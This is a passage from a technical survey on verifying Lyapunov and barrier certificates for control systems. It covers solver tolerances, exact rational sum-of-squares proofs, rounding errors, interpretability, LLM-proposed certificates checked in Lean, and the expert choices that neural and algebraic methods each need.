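Algebraic proofs have no gaps between samples, but the solver's numbers usually satisfy the identity only to a tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶. YALMIP's *Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions*, a guide to a toolbox that passes sum-of-squares (SOS) problems to SDP solvers, explains that most solvers' intermediate matrices slightly violate some constraints, and the final answer often does too. Depending on how the toolbox sets up the problem, either the coefficients don't quite match or the Gram matrix has a slightly negative eigenvalue.

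An error this small can turn a false statement into an apparent theorem. The polynomial

p = (x² − 1)² − 10⁻⁷

is negative at x = 1. But the Gram matrix of (x² − 1)² has no negative eigenvalues and matches every coefficient of p to within 10⁻⁷. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could return it and report that p is a sum of squares.

Johan Löfberg published a test in 2009 that separates such cases from real proofs. Suppose the Gram matrix Q has N rows, and each coefficient of mᵀQm is within r of the corresponding coefficient of p. Then p − mᵀQm can be written as mᵀEm, where every entry of E has absolute value at most r. Every eigenvalue of E then has absolute value at most Nr, so if the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least Nr, Q + E has no negative eigenvalues. Since p equals mᵀ(Q + E)m exactly, p is a sum of squares even though the solver's identity was slightly wrong.

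For p = x⁴ − x² + 1, the earlier Gram matrix with t = −⅔ has a smallest eigenvalue of ⅓. The matrix has three rows, so the test tolerates a mismatch of up to 1/9 in each coefficient. For the false example, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the test fails, as it should. The test also fails for x⁴ − x² + 1 if the solver returns t = −½ or t = −1, because those matrices have a zero eigenvalue too. If the solver matches the coefficients but leaves a negative eigenvalue, the test doesn't apply, and YALMIP calls the resulting certificate "theoretically useless".

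Searching for the largest region tends to remove the margin that this test needs. In the earlier proof for V = x², the remaining sum of squares was 2(1 − c)x², which vanishes as c approaches 1. YALMIP's guide suggests solving the problem once to find the best value, then again with the value fixed slightly below the best and no objective. Solvers then typically return a matrix near the middle of the permitted set. Here, using c = 0.999 shortens the verified interval by only 0.05% and leaves a coefficient of 0.002 on x².

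Monniaux and Corbineau (2011) point out that the set of solutions can have an empty interior, in which case the numerical method fails. For example, the Gram matrix for (x² − 1)² has one free parameter, t, and only t = −1 works. Lyapunov conditions easily cause the same problem. Since −V̇ is zero at the equilibrium, including the constant 1 among the monomials forces a zero onto the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Leaving the constant out can give the solution set an interior again.

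The safest remedy is to make the identity exact, as Peyrl and Parrilo, in *Computing Sum Of Squares Decompositions With Rational Coefficients*, do. They round the entries of the Gram matrix to fractions, adjust them until every coefficient matches exactly, and check that the matrix still has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose a solver returns t = −0.6666671 and a middle entry of 0.3333337 for x⁴ − x² + 1. Rounding to −0.67 and 0.33 makes the coefficient of x² equal to −1.01 instead of −1. That coefficient is the sum of three matrix entries, the two copies of t and the middle entry. Adding a third of the missing 0.01 to each gives exactly −⅔ and ⅓, and therefore

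x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − ⅔)² + ⅓x² + 5/9.

Anyone can check this by multiplying it out, so the solver's tolerance no longer matters. Like Löfberg's test, the method needs a margin because the adjustment can otherwise produce a negative eigenvalue. In addition, some polynomials with rational coefficients can be written as sums of squares only by using irrational coefficients.

Peruffo and colleagues call SOS methods "typically unsound". That is fair for raw solver output. In their tests, for example, Z3 refuted a candidate certificate from SOSTOOLS. The criticism does not apply to a polynomial whose identity has been made exact.

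### Rounding in verifiers and controllers

Neural verifiers also have tolerances, and whether these can produce a false proof depends on what they loosen. dReal loosens the search for violations, so it sometimes reports one that doesn't exist. For V = x² and ẋ = −x + x³, a tolerance of 0.001 lets it report any state with |x| below about 0.022 as a violation, because V̇ is only slightly negative there. These false reports slow verification or shrink the verified region, but they don't produce a false proof.

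A tolerance on the certificate's condition can let a false certificate pass. Li and colleagues' sample program accepts a candidate V if V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. The unstable loop x⁺ = 2x passes this check on the interval from −2 to 2 with V = 10⁻⁸x², because the left-hand side never exceeds about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Passing a check with an absolute tolerance therefore means little unless V is much larger than the tolerance on most of the region. The same is true of an SDP solver's tolerance.

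Rounding in computer arithmetic adds a further error. The bounds that α,β-CROWN uses are mathematically sound, but a program that rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent may compute a lower bound slightly above the true one. For a sum of 64 products, each at most 1 in size, the standard limit on the total rounding error is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in single precision and 5 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but the margins near an equilibrium are small too. At x = 0.01, V̇ for V = x² is also about −2 × 10⁻⁴. Interval arithmetic avoids the problem by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Requiring a margin larger than the worst rounding error also works.

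Rounding can make a neural verifier give a false result. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed image classifiers to exploit rounding, and a mixed-integer verifier wrongly reported them as robust. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in trained certificates. Trained candidates that fail verification, such as those that Ren and colleagues falsified in their experiments, are not examples of this problem, because verification correctly rejected them.

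The controller rounds its numbers too, and this can invalidate either kind of proof. Take the plant ẋ = x³ + u and the one-neuron controller

π(x) = 10⁸ − ReLU(x + 10⁸).

For |x| < 1 this is exactly −x, so V = x² proves that the loop converges. In single precision, however, x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, and the controller returns zero. The real system is then ẋ = x³, which diverges from every state except zero. Such an extreme weight is unlikely in practice, but *Physical AI* is right that a formal claim has to cover the computation and the implementation as well as the theorem. If the rounding error is known to be small, an engineer can include it in the disturbance bound of a robust certificate.

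## Can a person understand and check the certificate?

A certificate can be correct without helping an engineer understand why the machine behaves well. "Interpretable" can mean that a person can see why the function works, that an independent program can recheck the proof, or that a failed search shows what went wrong. A method that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

### Seeing why the function works

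The easiest certificates to understand come from physics. Take the damped pendulum again, and measure θ from the hanging position. Dividing its energy by mL², where L is the length of the rod, and shifting the result to zero at rest gives

V = ½θ̇² + (g/L)(1 − cos θ).

The first term is the energy of motion and the second is the energy of height. Friction only removes energy, so V never rises. The guaranteed region also makes physical sense, because reaching the top takes V = 2g/L. A pendulum that starts between −π and π with less than that can't swing over, so it ends up hanging still. Abate writes that control engineers usually build Lyapunov functions by hand this way, as energy functions based on the system's physics.

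The physical meaning fades as soon as the certificate has to do more. The energy fails the strict decrease condition, for example. In units where g/L and the damping term b/(mL²) both equal 1, one extra term repairs this:

V = ½θ̇² + 1 − cos θ + ½θ̇ sin θ,

−V̇ = (1 − ½cos θ)θ̇² + ½θ̇ sin θ + ½sin²θ.

The second line is at least ½(θ̇² + θ̇ sin θ + sin²θ), which is positive unless the pendulum is at rest at the bottom or the top. Anyone who knows some calculus can check this in a few minutes. But the term ½θ̇ sin θ is included only to make the algebra work and doesn't represent any energy.

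Energy is no help at all if a motor has to hold the pendulum upright, because no other resting position has more of it. The network that Dawson and colleagues trained for that task has 4,417 weights and biases. A full polynomial of degree six in two variables has only 28 coefficients, so polynomials look like the readable choice. With more variables they lose this advantage:

| State variables | Coefficients, degree six | Weights and biases, two layers of 64 |
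|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 4,417 |
| 6 | 924 | 4,673 |
| 12 | 18,564 | 5,057 |

Nobody learns why a robot is stable by reading 924 coefficients, any more than by reading 4,673 weights.

Polynomial coefficients have one advantage over network weights, since each polynomial function has only one set of them. If every term has even degree, for example, V must have the same value at x and −x. In a network, reordering the 64 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives about 10⁸⁹ different lists of weights for the same function, so a single weight means little by itself. With two state variables, a contour plot is more informative than the coefficients or the weights, and equally easy to draw for both kinds of function. With six, there are 15 pairs of axes to plot, and each plot has to hold the other four variables fixed.

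A certificate given by a small network can be easy to understand. For example, ReLU(x) + 2.2 ReLU(−x) proved the loop x⁺ = −2x + 1.6 ReLU(x) stable, and the formula shows why. A negative state doubles in size before it shrinks, so the certificate weights negative states 2.2 times as heavily as positive states of the same size.

A simple V also doesn't guarantee a simple explanation of how the controller works. Suppose V is the squared distance from the target and the controller is a network with hundreds of neurons. It is easy to understand that the controller shrinks this distance, but understanding why requires working through V̇ = 2x · f(x, π(x)), which contains all the controller's weights.

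### Learned searches that return formulas

Machine learning can also produce a certificate that is an ordinary formula rather than a network. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to take a system's equations as a string of symbols and output a Lyapunov function as another string.

Training such a model takes a huge number of solved examples, and nobody has a general method for solving them. Alfarano and colleagues therefore start from the answer. They choose V and then construct a system along which V cannot rise. For instance, V = x² + 2y² has the gradient (2x, 4y). Moving against the gradient lowers V, and moving at right angles to it, along (4y, −2x), leaves V unchanged. Adding x times the second direction to the first gives

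ẋ = −2x + 4xy, ẏ = −4y − 2x².

Here V̇ = −4x² − 16y², although V isn't apparent from the two equations. The main training set contained a million polynomial systems with two to five equations. Adding just 300 randomly drawn systems, for which a sum-of-squares (SOS) program had solved a slightly easier problem, made the model much better at systems built in other ways.

The model makes at most 50 guesses per system, and a separate program checks them. A guess must hold on the whole state space, but V̇ may be zero away from the equilibrium, as it is when V is the pendulum's energy. The table compares the model's success rates with those of an SOS routine modelled on SOSTOOLS.

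| Test systems | Transformer | SOS routine |
|---|---|---|
| Built backwards from V, like the training data | 99% | 15% |
| Polynomial, chosen because SOSTOOLS can solve them | 84% | – |
| Random polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 11.8% | 1.1% |
| Random polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Random non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | 12.7% | – |

The systems in the top row come from the same generator as the training data, which favours the transformer. The second row favours algebra because it contains only systems that SOSTOOLS can solve, and the transformer misses 16% of them. The random polynomial systems are the fairest test. On these, the transformer found roughly ten times as many certificates as the algebraic method. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the low percentages don't show how many solvable cases either method missed. On systems with two to five equations,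 the transformer took about 14 seconds per system, including the check, while the SOS routine took about 16 minutes.

The 12.7% success rate for non-polynomial systems, which comes from a model trained on a broader mixture of data, is based on a numerical search for violations. The SMT solver dReal confirmed only 8.3%, and only within a ball around the equilibrium. Alfarano and colleagues attribute the difference to timeouts.

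The transformer also found a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for the system of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, which has no polynomial one. The training setup made this easier, because the default building blocks for the training functions include ln(1 + x²), the term used in the earlier solution.

Alfarano and colleagues describe the search as a black box that produces explicit solutions. They gave an exam to 25 master's students in mathematics, who each had 30 minutes for three systems and together solved 9% of the problems. The exam tested whether people can find Lyapunov functions, but a user study of interpretability would have to measure whether they understand a finished formula better than a finished network.

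Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use a general language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead of one trained for the purpose. Their prompt asks for a concise formula with exact fractions, both for the certificate and for the controller if the system needs one. In one of their examples, the plant is

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀, ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

The state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Each input must lie between −1 and 1. The model proposed u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), together with a barrier function that, with the sign convention used so far, is

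B = x₁² + x₂² − 1.

This certificate claims that the state never leaves the unit disc. The starting states all lie inside that disc, and the nearest unsafe state is 1.83 from the origin. What remains is to show that B falls everywhere on the unit circle. Differentiating gives

−Ḃ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most ½, so the third term subtracts at most 0.7. The last term is never negative. So B falls at a rate of at least 0.3, and a reader can follow the entire argument.

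Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, some with as many as ten state variables. For 63 of those 81, the language model's initial proposal was enough. So a learned search can produce certificates as readable as any that people write by hand, while an algebraic search can produce one with 924 coefficients. But the language model's proposed controllers are also short formulas, so the results don't show that a short certificate can explain a large neural controller. Cao and colleagues also accept any certificate that meets the specification and do not try to enlarge its region, and a larger region might need a more complicated formula.

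### Checking the proof without trusting the search

A complete SOS proof consists of the certificate, its multipliers and their Gram matrices. If the identity is exact, a checking program only has to multiply out the polynomials, compare coefficients, and confirm that no matrix has a negative eigenvalue. For one inequality of degree six in six variables without multipliers, it compares 924 coefficients and tests one matrix with 84 rows. The checking program can be short, and anyone can write their own. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the matrices or whether the solver has bugs.

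This advantage exists only if somebody produces an exact identity. Cao and colleagues tested a method that learns polynomial certificates and checks them with a floating-point SOS program. The method solved seven of eight systems by its own criteria, but only three of the seven certificates passed a strict recheck. The other four may still be valid, since Cao and colleagues do not treat an inconclusive numerical result as showing that a certificate is false.

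A branch-and-bound proof is a list of box-shaped regions with a bound for each. The largest test by Vertovec and colleagues examined more than three million regions. If a program cuts every inconclusive region in two, at least half of the regions it examines are in the final proof, so rechecking it would mean recomputing some 1.5 million bounds. The checking program would also need correct bounding rules for every operation in the plant, the controller and the certificate. A second team could write such a program, but it would be much longer than one that multiplies polynomials. An engineer who receives only the word "verified", or an SMT solver's report that no violation exists, has to trust the code that produced it.

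Proof assistants reduce the amount of code that people have to trust. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a program writes the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so a mistake in the proof leads to a rejection instead of a false theorem. LLM2Cert splits each certificate into separate conditions and sends most of them to SMT solvers. If the solvers can't settle a condition, the language model tries to prove it in Lean. In the example above, the solver cvc5 ran out of time after 30 seconds on the condition that B falls on the circle. The model's first two Lean proofs failed because of a wrong lemma name and a wrongly applied lemma. The kernel accepted the third, which uses the same bounds as the argument above.

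The 81 verified certificates involve 296 conditions, of which SMT solvers settled 253 and Lean 43. For 52 of the certificates, no condition went to Lean, so they still depend on the solvers' code. Using Lean for everything would be slow. Cao and colleagues tried each approach alone on the same 81 certificates:

| | SMT solvers only | Lean only |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial systems verified | 41 of 41 | 30 of 41 |
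| Other systems verified | 18 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Average time per verified certificate | 3.7 s | 579 s |

The comparison covers only certificates that the combined method had already verified, so the perfect score for polynomial systems doesn't mean that SMT solvers can handle every polynomial.

Lean can check the proof rule as well as the certificate. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that their barrier conditions imply safety. In continuous time, these conditions require B to strictly decrease wherever it is zero, which rules out B = x³, the false certificate in the first section. But Lean's kernel cannot check whether the equations describe the right machine or whether the unsafe set is the intended one, so a person still has to read the theorem statement.

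Proof assistants can be used with both types of certificate. Cao and colleagues mention three examples. A 2018 proof in Rocq, then called Coq, is about a controller for an inverted pendulum. A 2025 project checks exact SOS Lyapunov certificates in Minlog, and work from 2026 checks bounds for neural controllers in Lean.

### What a failed attempt reveals

When a semidefinite program (SDP) is infeasible, no certificate exists within the chosen template and multiplier degrees. The system may be unstable, the degree may be too low, or the region may be too large, and infeasibility alone doesn't show which. Dawson and colleagues make the same point about fitting basis functions to simulated data, where infeasibility shows only that the basis was unsuitable.

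Solvers usually return a set of numbers that proves this verdict, and an expert can sometimes identify the cause from them. For example, suppose a user asks for a V with −V̇ ≥ x² on |x| ≤ 1.2 for the system ẋ = −x + x³. At the equilibrium x = 1, V̇ is 0 for every V, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 1. One valid set of numbers is 1, 1, 1, and so on, which an expert can recognize as the successive powers of x at this equilibrium. A solver may instead return a mixture of these powers and those for the equilibrium at x = −1. Sometimes the numbers don't correspond to any states, as with Motzkin's polynomial.

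A verifier that refutes a candidate returns a state as a counterexample. For the loop x⁺ = −2x + 1.6 ReLU(x), that state was x = −1, and an engineer who sees it move to 2 can tell that negative states double in magnitude. But this loop is stable, so refuting a candidate does not prove that the system is unstable. Only a trajectory that fails to settle or enters the unsafe set refutes the claim about the system.

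Concrete counterexamples are an advantage of the checking method, whatever kind of function it checks. Z3, for example, refuted a polynomial from SOSTOOLS by finding a counterexample. Other failures are less informative. A state that dReal reports only because of its tolerance does not show whether the certificate is valid, and a timeout provides even less information. LLM2Cert left 24 systems unresolved. Of those 24 runs, 19 ended because a step ran out of time, and only three contained a confirmed violation.

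Cao and colleagues also tested how much detailed error reports help a language model repair failed proofs. They had the model retry 26 conditions for which its first Lean proof had failed. With only a notice that the proof had failed, it repaired one. With the compiler's raw error messages, it repaired 17. With feedback that gave the error's type and location, the remaining goal, and suggested existing lemmas to replace unknown names, it repaired 21. The raw messages accounted for most of the improvement, and the further gain from 17 to 21 is small for a single experiment. A language model also may not need the same information as an engineer.

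## How much expert knowledge does each method need?

Designing a certificate by hand takes "a good deal of intuition and luck", according to Dawson and colleagues, because a person has to find both a suitable formula and its coefficients. A sum-of-squares (SOS) search finds the coefficients, but the user still has to choose the polynomial's form. Dawson and colleagues see it as an advantage of neural certificates that nobody has to design a set of basis functions. But they also write that the field's understanding of how much training data is enough rests "largely on intuition and experience", so learning a certificate still requires judgement.

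### Decisions before an algebraic search

The user of an SOS program has to choose the degree of V. This is fairly easy because raising the degree never rules out a certificate, since the quartics include all the quadratics. A user can start at degree two and raise it until the solver succeeds or the computer runs out of memory.

Each multiplier also needs a degree, and it often works to choose one that gives the product of the multiplier and the region's polynomial the same degree as V̇. For ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², V̇ has degree four and the region's polynomial c − x² has degree two, so the multiplier should have degree two, as 2x² did in the earlier proof.

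Choosing a shape function takes more judgement. Suppose the region of attraction extends 1 unit in position and 50 in velocity. If the user picks discs as the shape, enlarging the region found by the search no longer improves the objective once that region contains a disc of radius 1, even if it covers only a small part of the velocities. Ellipses 50 times as long in velocity as in position would work better, but the user must already know roughly what the region looks like to choose them. Jones and Peet's method replaces the shape function with an integral, and the user must then choose the area of integration.

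Methods that alternate between two SDPs also need a starting region, which usually comes from the linearised system. Linearisation doesn't provide one for ẋ = −x³, because the linear approximation is ẋ = 0. Its solutions stay constant instead of converging to zero, so the matrix equation for a quadratic Lyapunov function has no solution. Someone has to notice that V = x² still works, since V̇ = −2x⁴.

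### Making a pendulum polynomial

The equation of a pendulum contains a sine, which the substitution suggested earlier for the two-machine power system can remove. Write ω for the angular velocity, and choose units in which the damped pendulum obeys θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −sin θ − ω. With s = sin θ and c = cos θ as variables in place of θ, the equations become

ṡ = cω, ċ = −sω, ω̇ = −s − ω.

Replacing an angle's sine and cosine with the variables s and c is exact, but the new variables can take values that no angle produces, such as s = 0 and c = 10. The proof therefore has to include the constraint s² + c² = 1.

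The function with the extra cross term from the previous section becomes V = ½ω² + 1 − c + ½sω, and

−V̇ = (1 − ½c)ω² + ½sω + ½s².

At s = 0, c = 10 and ω = 1 this equals −4, so no solver can prove it non-negative for all s, c and ω. With the constraint, the proof is

−V̇ = ½(ω² + sω + s²) + ¼ω²((1 − c)² + s²) + ¼ω²(1 − s² − c²).

The first two terms are never negative, and the third is zero for every real pendulum. A solver can find this identity by itself, but the user has to supply the three equations and the constraint, and know that the equilibrium is now at s = 0, c = 1, ω = 0 instead of the origin. The extra variable also enlarges the Gram matrix of a quartic from 6 rows to 10.

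Exponentials are harder to handle than sines and cosines. If the plant contains eˣ, setting z = eˣ gives the polynomial equation ż = zẋ, but no polynomial equation links z to x. The user has to choose inequalities to relate them, such as z ≥ 1 + x, and the proof can fail if these allow too many combinations of x and z that violate z = eˣ.

### Decisions before training

Neural methods also require many decisions, and most of them have a counterpart in the algebraic search.

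| What someone has to settle | Algebraic search | Neural training |
|---|---|---|
| Family of functions | Degree of V | Depth, width and activation function |
| Where the conditions apply | Region and multipliers | Box that supplies the samples |
| What counts as a better result | Shape function or integral | Weights of the terms in the loss |
| Starting point | Quadratic function from the linearised system | Initial weights, often a starting controller |
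| Form of the plant | Polynomial equations | Operations that the verifier supports |
| When to give up | Highest degree, solver tolerance | Time limit, tolerance, rule for cutting boxes |

The choice of sampling box can matter much more in high dimensions. In their work on two-stage training, Li and colleagues say that random samples from a well-chosen box can work in low dimensions, but that the region of attraction fills a vanishing share of the box as the dimension grows. A ball that just fits in a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in twelve. Making the box twice as wide as necessary along every axis cuts the twelve-dimensional share by a further factor of 4,096. This is why their training program expands the box automatically.

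In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues make the strongest claim for automation. They object that symbolic methods rely on the user for a good template, and say their counterexample-guided method needs no hints. The user still supplies the domain and the network's depth and width. They tested these choices on the system of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, looking for a Lyapunov function V that decreases throughout a disc of radius R. The table gives some of their times in seconds.

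| R | 2 neurons | 5 neurons | 50 neurons | 200 neurons | Two layers, 10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 11.41 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 3.68 | 1.90 | 11.46 | 119.40 | 222.12 |
| 500 | timeout | 70.65 | 12.01 | 371.65 | timeout |

Each hidden neuron in these networks squares its input, so a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of squares of linear expressions, which is a quadratic polynomial in x and y. Two neurons can represent every positive quadratic form in two variables, and using 200 adds no others. A second hidden layer raises the degree to four. The user therefore still chooses a polynomial template, but does so by choosing the network's architecture.

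The width affected the search. At R = 500, the network with two neurons timed out, although it can represent the same certificates as the one with 50, which took 12 seconds. The best width also changed with R. Adding a second layer doesn't remove any solutions, because the square of a valid quadratic V is a valid quartic, but all five two-layer networks that Abate and colleagues tried timed out at R = 500. In an SDP, a larger template can only add solutions, though it takes more time and reduces numerical accuracy. In training, a larger network can fail where a smaller one succeeds, so the user can't just choose the largest network that fits in memory.

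Someone good at algebra could have skipped the search. The function V = x² + ¼R²y² works for every R, because

−½V̇ = x²(1 − ½y)² + ¼y²(R² − x² − y²) + ¼y⁴.

Its largest sublevel set inside the disc is an ellipse that extends R units along the x-axis but only 2 along the y-axis. At R = 100, the ellipse covers 2% of the disc, and no other quadratic V gives a noticeably larger region. Enlarging the disc therefore lengthens the verified region without widening it.

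### Expert structure inside the network

Neural methods often work better when an expert supplies part of the answer. For their seven-state car, Dawson and colleagues began with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that minimises a weighted total of squared errors and squared inputs for the linearised car. They started training from the quadratic Lyapunov function of the linearised car under this controller. They also replaced two of the car's angles with their sines and cosines so that V has the same value after a full turn. The same substitution makes the pendulum's dynamics polynomial.

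Dawson and colleagues trained the network on two extreme cases, maximum steering effort to the left and to the right, and used the form of the equations to extend the result to the paths in between. An SOS search had failed on this car because of numerical problems, even with polynomial approximations. The neural method worked, but with considerable help from control theory. The researchers say that starting from LQR improves convergence, but give no figures for training without it.

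In another of their examples, a mobile robot avoids obstacles using laser range measurements. Its barrier function is

B = network output + d − distance to the nearest obstacle,

where d is a fixed clearance. If the network's output is zero, B is positive exactly when the robot is too close to something, so training only has to correct a sensible first guess. Dawson and colleagues trained the robot's certificates in one randomly generated environment, and the robot then navigated others without retraining.

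Bechihi and Kapnopoulos build the linearised system into the certificate permanently:

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx, with P = αP₁ − ggᵀ.

Here φ is the network, g is its gradient at the equilibrium, and P₁ gives a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearised system. Close to the equilibrium, the first term is approximately (g · x)², which the −ggᵀ in P cancels. This leaves αxᵀP₁x, so V decreases near the equilibrium whatever weights training produces.

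The number α must be large enough to keep P positive definite. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos set it to β times a safe minimum, with β > 1. Their formula for the minimum also restricts the shape of V. Both (φ(x) − φ(0))² and (g · x)² are at most 1/β of the quadratic function αxᵀP₁x, so V always lies between 1 − 1/β and 1 + 1/β times that function. With β = 2, the verified region's extent relative to the quadratic function's ellipse can differ between directions by a factor of at most √3 (about 1.7). A β close to 1 gives the network much more freedom to shape the region.

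Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use a loss that counts sampled states instead of adding up several kinds of violation, so the user doesn't have to balance the terms. Gradient-based training can't use a count directly, so they replace it with smooth functions, whose steepness the user must choose. They add a margin to the condition on V̇. The user also chooses the box, learning rate, network size and grid (50 by 50 in their tests). Bechihi and Kapnopoulos report no run without the quadratic term, so its contribution to their larger verified regions is unknown.

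*LyZNet* reports proof times with and without expert structure, although for quadratic certificates and not for trained networks. For a system with ten state variables, it compares a single proof for the whole system with one that treats the system as five linked pairs of variables. With each variable between −4 and 4, the single proof took 4.3 seconds and the proof by pairs took 0.12 seconds. With each variable between −10 and 10, the single proof had not finished after 12 hours, while the proof by pairs took about 2 seconds. The software carries out the decomposition, but its developers say the variables are assigned to groups by hand, and they hope networks will learn to find the grouping.

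### What software can supply

FOSSIL, a later tool from some of the same researchers as *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, combines their methods for Lyapunov and barrier functions and can use either Z3 or dReal as its verifier. Its users don't have to write the training loop or translate the conditions into logic, but it does not guarantee a large verified region. *LyZNet* reports that on the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 1, Fossil 2.0 verified a smaller region than the one verified with a quadratic function. The paper doesn't give the settings for Fossil, so an experienced user might have obtained a larger one.

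*LyZNet* needs only a short script from the user. In its developers' printed example, the user specifies the equations, a box-shaped domain, 3,000 simulated samples, two layers of 30 neurons, a learning rate, 300,000 training points and 20 passes through those points. Building the software took a mathematician's knowledge of Zubov's equation, but users don't need to be able to derive it.

Algebraic tools save similar work. SOSTOOLS and YALMIP turn polynomial inequalities into SDPs, so the user doesn't have to set up a Gram matrix, and a short program can raise the degree automatically. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues describe an interface that accepts existing dReal scripts after a change to the import line, so an engineer who knows dReal can use α,β-CROWN without learning its commands.

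Trial and error can replace much of the remaining expertise in optimisation and machine learning. A verifier rejects bad candidates, so a user can try settings without understanding them, but the time this takes depends on the number of combinations. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations. On the developers' older laptop, training a *LyZNet* certificate took about 500 seconds and verifying it took 200 to 2,000 seconds, so trying every combination would take 8 to 30 days. By contrast, an SOS user who tries degrees two, four, six and eight makes four attempts.

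Knowledge of the physics is harder to replace. The engineers who design or operate the machine know the limits of its motors, the states in which it can start, and which variables form natural groups. They may also recognise an energy function or see that the system is monotone. A control theorist can turn these facts into constraints and multipliers, and a machine learning specialist can build them into a network. *LLM2Cert* showed that a language model can also propose formulas. But none of the three can work out from the equations of motion alone what the machine must avoid.

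### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A poor choice of degree, network or shape function usually wastes time. The search fails or the verified region is smaller than it could be, and the user can see either result. A mistake in defining the unsafe set is more dangerous because the method can still appear to work.

In Dawson and colleagues' survey, a satellite has to stay more than 0.25 units from its target to avoid a collision and less than 1.5 units away to keep observing it. The unsafe states are therefore those where the distance r is at most 0.25 or at least 1.5. An online copy of the survey gives the set as 0.25 ≥ r ≤ 1.5, probably because of a typing or conversion error. Read literally, this means only r ≤ 0.25, which omits the upper limit.

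Suppose an engineer used that version with a controller that flew the satellite away at ṙ = 1 from any starting distance of at least 0.3. Then B = 0.3 − r satisfies all the conditions for a barrier function, since it is at most zero on the initial states, positive on the supposed unsafe states, and always decreasing. The proof is correct even though the satellite never comes back. A neural method would have the same problem, because the verifier and the program that labels the training samples would both use the wrong definition. More samples or a stricter verifier would not reveal the error.

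This mistake can also occur in the geometry. If a robot has a radius of 0.3 and must avoid a disc of radius 1, its centre has to stay out of a disc of radius 1.3. A proof that treats the robot as a point allows its edge to reach 0.3 units into the obstacle.

Translating a claim into a form that the verifier accepts can also change the claim. Li and colleagues call this translation "often the most subtle step". For example, their discrete-time Lyapunov check accepts any state with V(x) ≥ ρ, because such a state lies outside the claimed region. If a user types V(x) ≤ ρ by mistake and ρ is larger than every value of V in the box, every state passes and the program returns "verified" for any system, including an unstable one.

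One quick check is to have someone who knows the machine list a few states it must never reach, before looking at the certificate, and then to evaluate B at each of them. The satellite's B is −1.7 at a distance of 2 units, where it should be positive, so this one state is enough to reveal the missing limit.

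## What is gained by learning a candidate and proving it algebraically?

Several research groups combine the two methods. They train a network that multiplies out to an ordinary polynomial, then use a sum-of-squares (SOS) solver to try to prove that the polynomial is a valid certificate. In one comparison on 36 systems, the combined method found barrier functions for more systems than either method alone, but it was slower than SOS alone wherever SOS succeeded.

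### A network that is also a polynomial

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit that squares its input. It computes

(ax + by)² = a²x² + 2abxy + b²y².

Training adjusts a and b, and the solver receives the three coefficients on the right. A single unit's output is always a perfect square, but several units with positive and negative output weights can produce every quadratic. For example, xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

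Each additional layer doubles the candidate's degree, as in the squaring networks of Abate and colleagues. Three layers give a polynomial of degree eight, which in six variables has 3,003 coefficients and a Gram matrix with 210 rows. Extra depth adds little computation to training but soon adds a lot to the SOS check.

*Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the square with a product of two different linear expressions, so that one unit can represent xy. With enough units, both designs can represent every quadratic, but the product network seems easier to train. In one of the paper's tests, on eight systems, the product network led to a proof for all eight and the squaring network for five.

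### Why fixing the candidate helps

A barrier function B has to fall wherever B = 0. SOS programs often enforce this by requiring

−Ḃ + λB > 0

on the whole state space, where λ is a polynomial that may take either sign. At states with B = 0 the second term vanishes, which leaves Ḃ < 0.

If the solver has to find both B and λ, their product makes the problem non-convex. For example, the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both have a product of 3, but their average, (2, 2), has a product of 4, so a point between two solutions may not be a solution. This kind of problem is a bilinear matrix inequality, which is NP-hard in general.

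Fixing either λ or B makes the problem convex. The traditional choice is to fix λ and search for B, but a poor λ can rule out every B. For example, in the system ẋ = −x + x³, we can use the same sets as earlier, with initial states x² ≤ ¼, unsafe states x² ≥ 0.81 and state space x² ≤ 1. At the equilibria x = 0 and x = 1, Ḃ is zero, so the condition becomes λB > 0. Since B can't be positive at the initial state 0 and must be positive at the unsafe state 1, λ has to be negative at 0 and positive at 1, so no constant λ works for any B.

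Now fix B = x² − ½ and let the solver look for λ. One answer is λ = x² − ½, because

−Ḃ + λB = ¼ + x²(1 − x²).

(The simpler condition Ḃ ≤ 0 also works for this B and needs no λ, but in general it excludes every B that rises anywhere in the state space.)

Fixing B also lets the solver treat the barrier conditions as separate, smaller problems, because each remaining multiplier appears in only one of them. The drawback is that a failed check shows only that this B cannot be proved with multipliers of the chosen degree.

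### The training loop

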